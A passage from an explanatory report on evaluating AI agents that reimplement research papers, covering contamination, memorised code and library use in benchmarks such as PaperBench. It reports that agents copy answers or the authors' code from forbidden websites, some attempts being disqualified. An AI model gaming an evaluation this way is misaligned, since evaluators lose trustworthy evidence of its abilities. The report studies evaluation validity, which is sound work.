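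Copying also weakens the evidence that a success provides about the paper. Suppose the agent in the plant-disease example copies the answer in 30% of its attempts, whether or not the result is sound, and does the work properly in the other 70%. Its chance of success is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 if the result is sound and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 if it isn't. If we can't tell which attempts were copied, a success raises the probability that the result is sound from 0.7 to about 0.80, compared with 0.92 if the agent never copied.

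### Code from the web or from memory

An agent asked to reimplement a paper can also copy the authors' code, which is online for nearly all of the PaperBench papers. Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 attempts for using forbidden websites. That count is a minimum, because a search for listed addresses can't find code copied from an unlisted site.

Leakage through web searches also affects other tests. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examined agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web, and found that their high scores came at least partly from answers leaked online. It recommends giving every agent the same closed collection of documents. For a reimplementation task, that collection would have to include software documentation and the works the target paper cites, or the agent would lose legitimate help along with the forbidden code.

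Testers can't stop a model from using code it has memorised. In April 2025, Starace and colleagues thought memorised code had probably not affected their results, since the papers were recent, but warned that it might help future models. The papers were about two years old when Qwen published its scores of around 90% in August 2026. Memorised code is therefore more likely to have raised those scores than the 21% from 2025, though nobody has measured by how much.

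To look for memorisation, Kohler and colleagues compared agents' results on five economics papers published before the end of the model's training data and five published after it. The agents did slightly better on the newer papers, but the difference was not significant, and a test with only ten papers could easily have missed a moderate effect. Most of the original code for their main set of papers was in Stata or R, while the agents wrote Python, so an agent would have had to translate any code it had memorised. Machine-learning researchers mostly use Python, which makes memorised code from their papers easier to reuse.

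A related task gives some evidence that models remember papers from training. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych asked models to find mismatches between papers and code, most of the leading models did worst on the newest papers. Newer papers may be harder for other reasons, but we would expect this pattern if models had seen the older ones in training. When the models got the code without the paper, they still found about half as many real mismatches as they did with both. To find these, they must have relied on comments and summaries in the repository, or on what they remembered of the paper.

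Memorization is less of a problem when a paper's authors never published their code, as in the reimplementation tasks of *RECLAIM*, because there is no original program to remember. All four agents in that test are newer than the papers, so they may still have seen the text, and someone else may have published an implementation. But success on these papers is better evidence that an agent can write the code than success on a paper with a popular repository.

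### Does using a library count as working from scratch?

An agent reimplementing a paper can reasonably use libraries for routine work such as multiplying matrices or reading image files, as the original authors did. A test that banned them would mostly measure persistence at routine coding. PaperBench lets agents install packages but doesn't let them use the authors' repository or anyone else's reimplementation. These two rules conflict if a package contains the paper's method.

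For the leaf classifier, an agent could reasonably import standard neural network layers and training procedures. If a library included the authors' new network, importing it would skip the main part of the task. A sensible rule is that the agent may import whatever the authors took for granted but must write whatever the paper presents as new. Testers can enforce this by checking the packages an agent installs and the websites it visits. The rule also has to change over time, because successful methods tend to end up in libraries.

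A library doesn't always make the task easier. One of the papers used by Kohler and colleagues reports an F-statistic, which here measures the strength of a statistical model, without specifying which version. Claude Code used the version built into a Python library and got a poor grade for the table. GPT-5.4 with OpenCode worked out that the authors had probably used another version, wrote the calculation itself and came closer to the published values.

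Libraries can also supply details that a paper omits. If an agent has to reproduce the original PPO paper and installs a library with the standard code, it gets all nine undocumented changes without having to know about them, and will probably match the published scores. A match obtained this way shows that the agent can find and use the right software, but not that anyone could get those scores from the paper alone. If a later paper merely uses PPO to train a robot, installing the library is ordinary practice, because the authors probably installed one too.
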